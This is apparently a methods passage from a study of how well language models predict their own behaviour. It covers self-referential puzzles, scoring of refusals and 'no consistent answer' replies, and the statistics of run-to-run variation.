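| Plain question | Puzzle | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | A | correct prediction, correct logic |
| yes | B or C | correct prediction, faulty logic |
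| no | B | wrong prediction, correct logic |
| no | C | wrong prediction, faulty logic |
| no | A | wrong prediction, and a lucky error in logic |

A model might also predict "yes" in one run and "no" in the other, which would look like an error in logic. Asking both questions several times would show how often its predictions change. To test the logic alone, the researcher can state the value of b in the puzzle, as "yes" in one version and "no" in the other.

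The puzzle score alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model predicts b correctly on 80% of items and gets the logic right on 90%, the two kinds of error are independent, and faulty logic leads equally often to each of the other two letters. The model then chooses the right letter on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 73% of items. A second model with perfect logic that predicts b correctly on only 73% of items would get the same score. The plain question separates the two models, because the first scores 80% on it and the second 73%.

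The plain question is better for measuring self-knowledge alone, since the puzzle only adds ways to fail. The puzzle is useful for testing whether a model can apply its self-knowledge to a problem in which its own answer affects which answer is right.

### Refusals

A model may refuse during the behaviour runs or when asked for its prediction. For the behaviour runs, the researcher should define b so that every possible output counts as "yes" or "no". A model that declines to continue the list hasn't named an African country, so that run counts towards "no". The researcher has to state this rule in the prediction question.

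Studies differ on what to do when a model doesn't give a usable prediction. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* counts badly formatted answers as wrong, though for its difficulty task it also reports accuracy on valid answers only. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* leaves out replies without a valid judgement. If a model makes a usable prediction on 60 of 100 items and is right on 45, it scores 45% when missing predictions count as wrong and 75% when the researcher leaves them out. Counting them as wrong treats reluctance to answer as a lack of self-knowledge, but leaving them out can reward a model for answering only the easy items.

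It is best to report both figures, along with the share of items the model answered. Bae kept unreadable answers in the total and calculated the largest and smallest effects those answers could have hidden. In the example, the model's score could be from 45% to 85%, depending on what it would have predicted on the other 40 items. If two models' ranges overlap, the researcher can't say which predicts itself better on the full set.

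Refusals can also depend on the model's settings. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 5 refused one of Blandfort and Pawar's questions about forbidden tools, but answered it with reasoning on. They treated each reasoning setting as a separate model, so they never compared predictions made in one setting with behaviour measured in the other.

### Claims that no answer is consistent

A model may reply that the three-letter puzzle has no consistent answer. If the researcher offers this reply as an option, they have to define it in the question to mean that no letter would be correct if the model chose it. That is false for both values of b, so the reply is wrong. The researcher should count it separately from wrong letters, as a possible phantom paradox.

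The test set needs some puzzles in which no letter would be correct if chosen, so that "inconsistent" is sometimes the right answer. Otherwise, a model could learn to ignore that option. Bae's full set of 144 circular problems had 36 for each of the four possible answers, including "inconsistent".

A model that can't tell which country it would name may still have solved the logic and found that the answer is A or B, depending on b. A separate option such as "I can't predict my behaviour" would let it report this. Without that option, it might choose "no consistent answer" as the closest fit, and the researcher would wrongly record an error in logic.

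### Answers that vary between runs

Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write code that finds the largest element of a list. The code used an explicit loop in two of five runs, and in all five after an edit that asked for three oddly named helper variables. The most common behaviour had changed, so Claude's prediction that the edit would make no difference counted as wrong. But if the true rate of loops before the edit was 40%, another five runs would have shown a majority of loops 32% of the time, and "no difference" would then probably have been the right answer.

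More runs help most when a model has a clear tendency. If it names an African country 90% of the time, five runs will give the wrong majority less than 1% of the time. If it names one 60% of the time, even 21 runs will give the wrong majority 17% of the time.

The researcher can leave out prompts on which the model is so evenly split. The rule for dropping them should depend only on the measured behaviour, as it did when Blandfort and Pawar excluded measurements too noisy to score. A rule that also used the predictions could exclude the model's wrong predictions from the test. Dropping these prompts makes the test easier, however, and limits its conclusions to fairly consistent behaviour.

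An item that asks for a rate can include prompts on which the model's behavior varies from run to run. But the measured rate is uncertain. With 20 runs and a true rate of 0.6, its standard error is about 0.11, so even a model that predicted the true rate exactly would have an average squared error of about 0.012. The three-letter puzzle can't use rates because its rules need a definite "yes" or "no", so it should use only prompts on which the model nearly always does the same thing.
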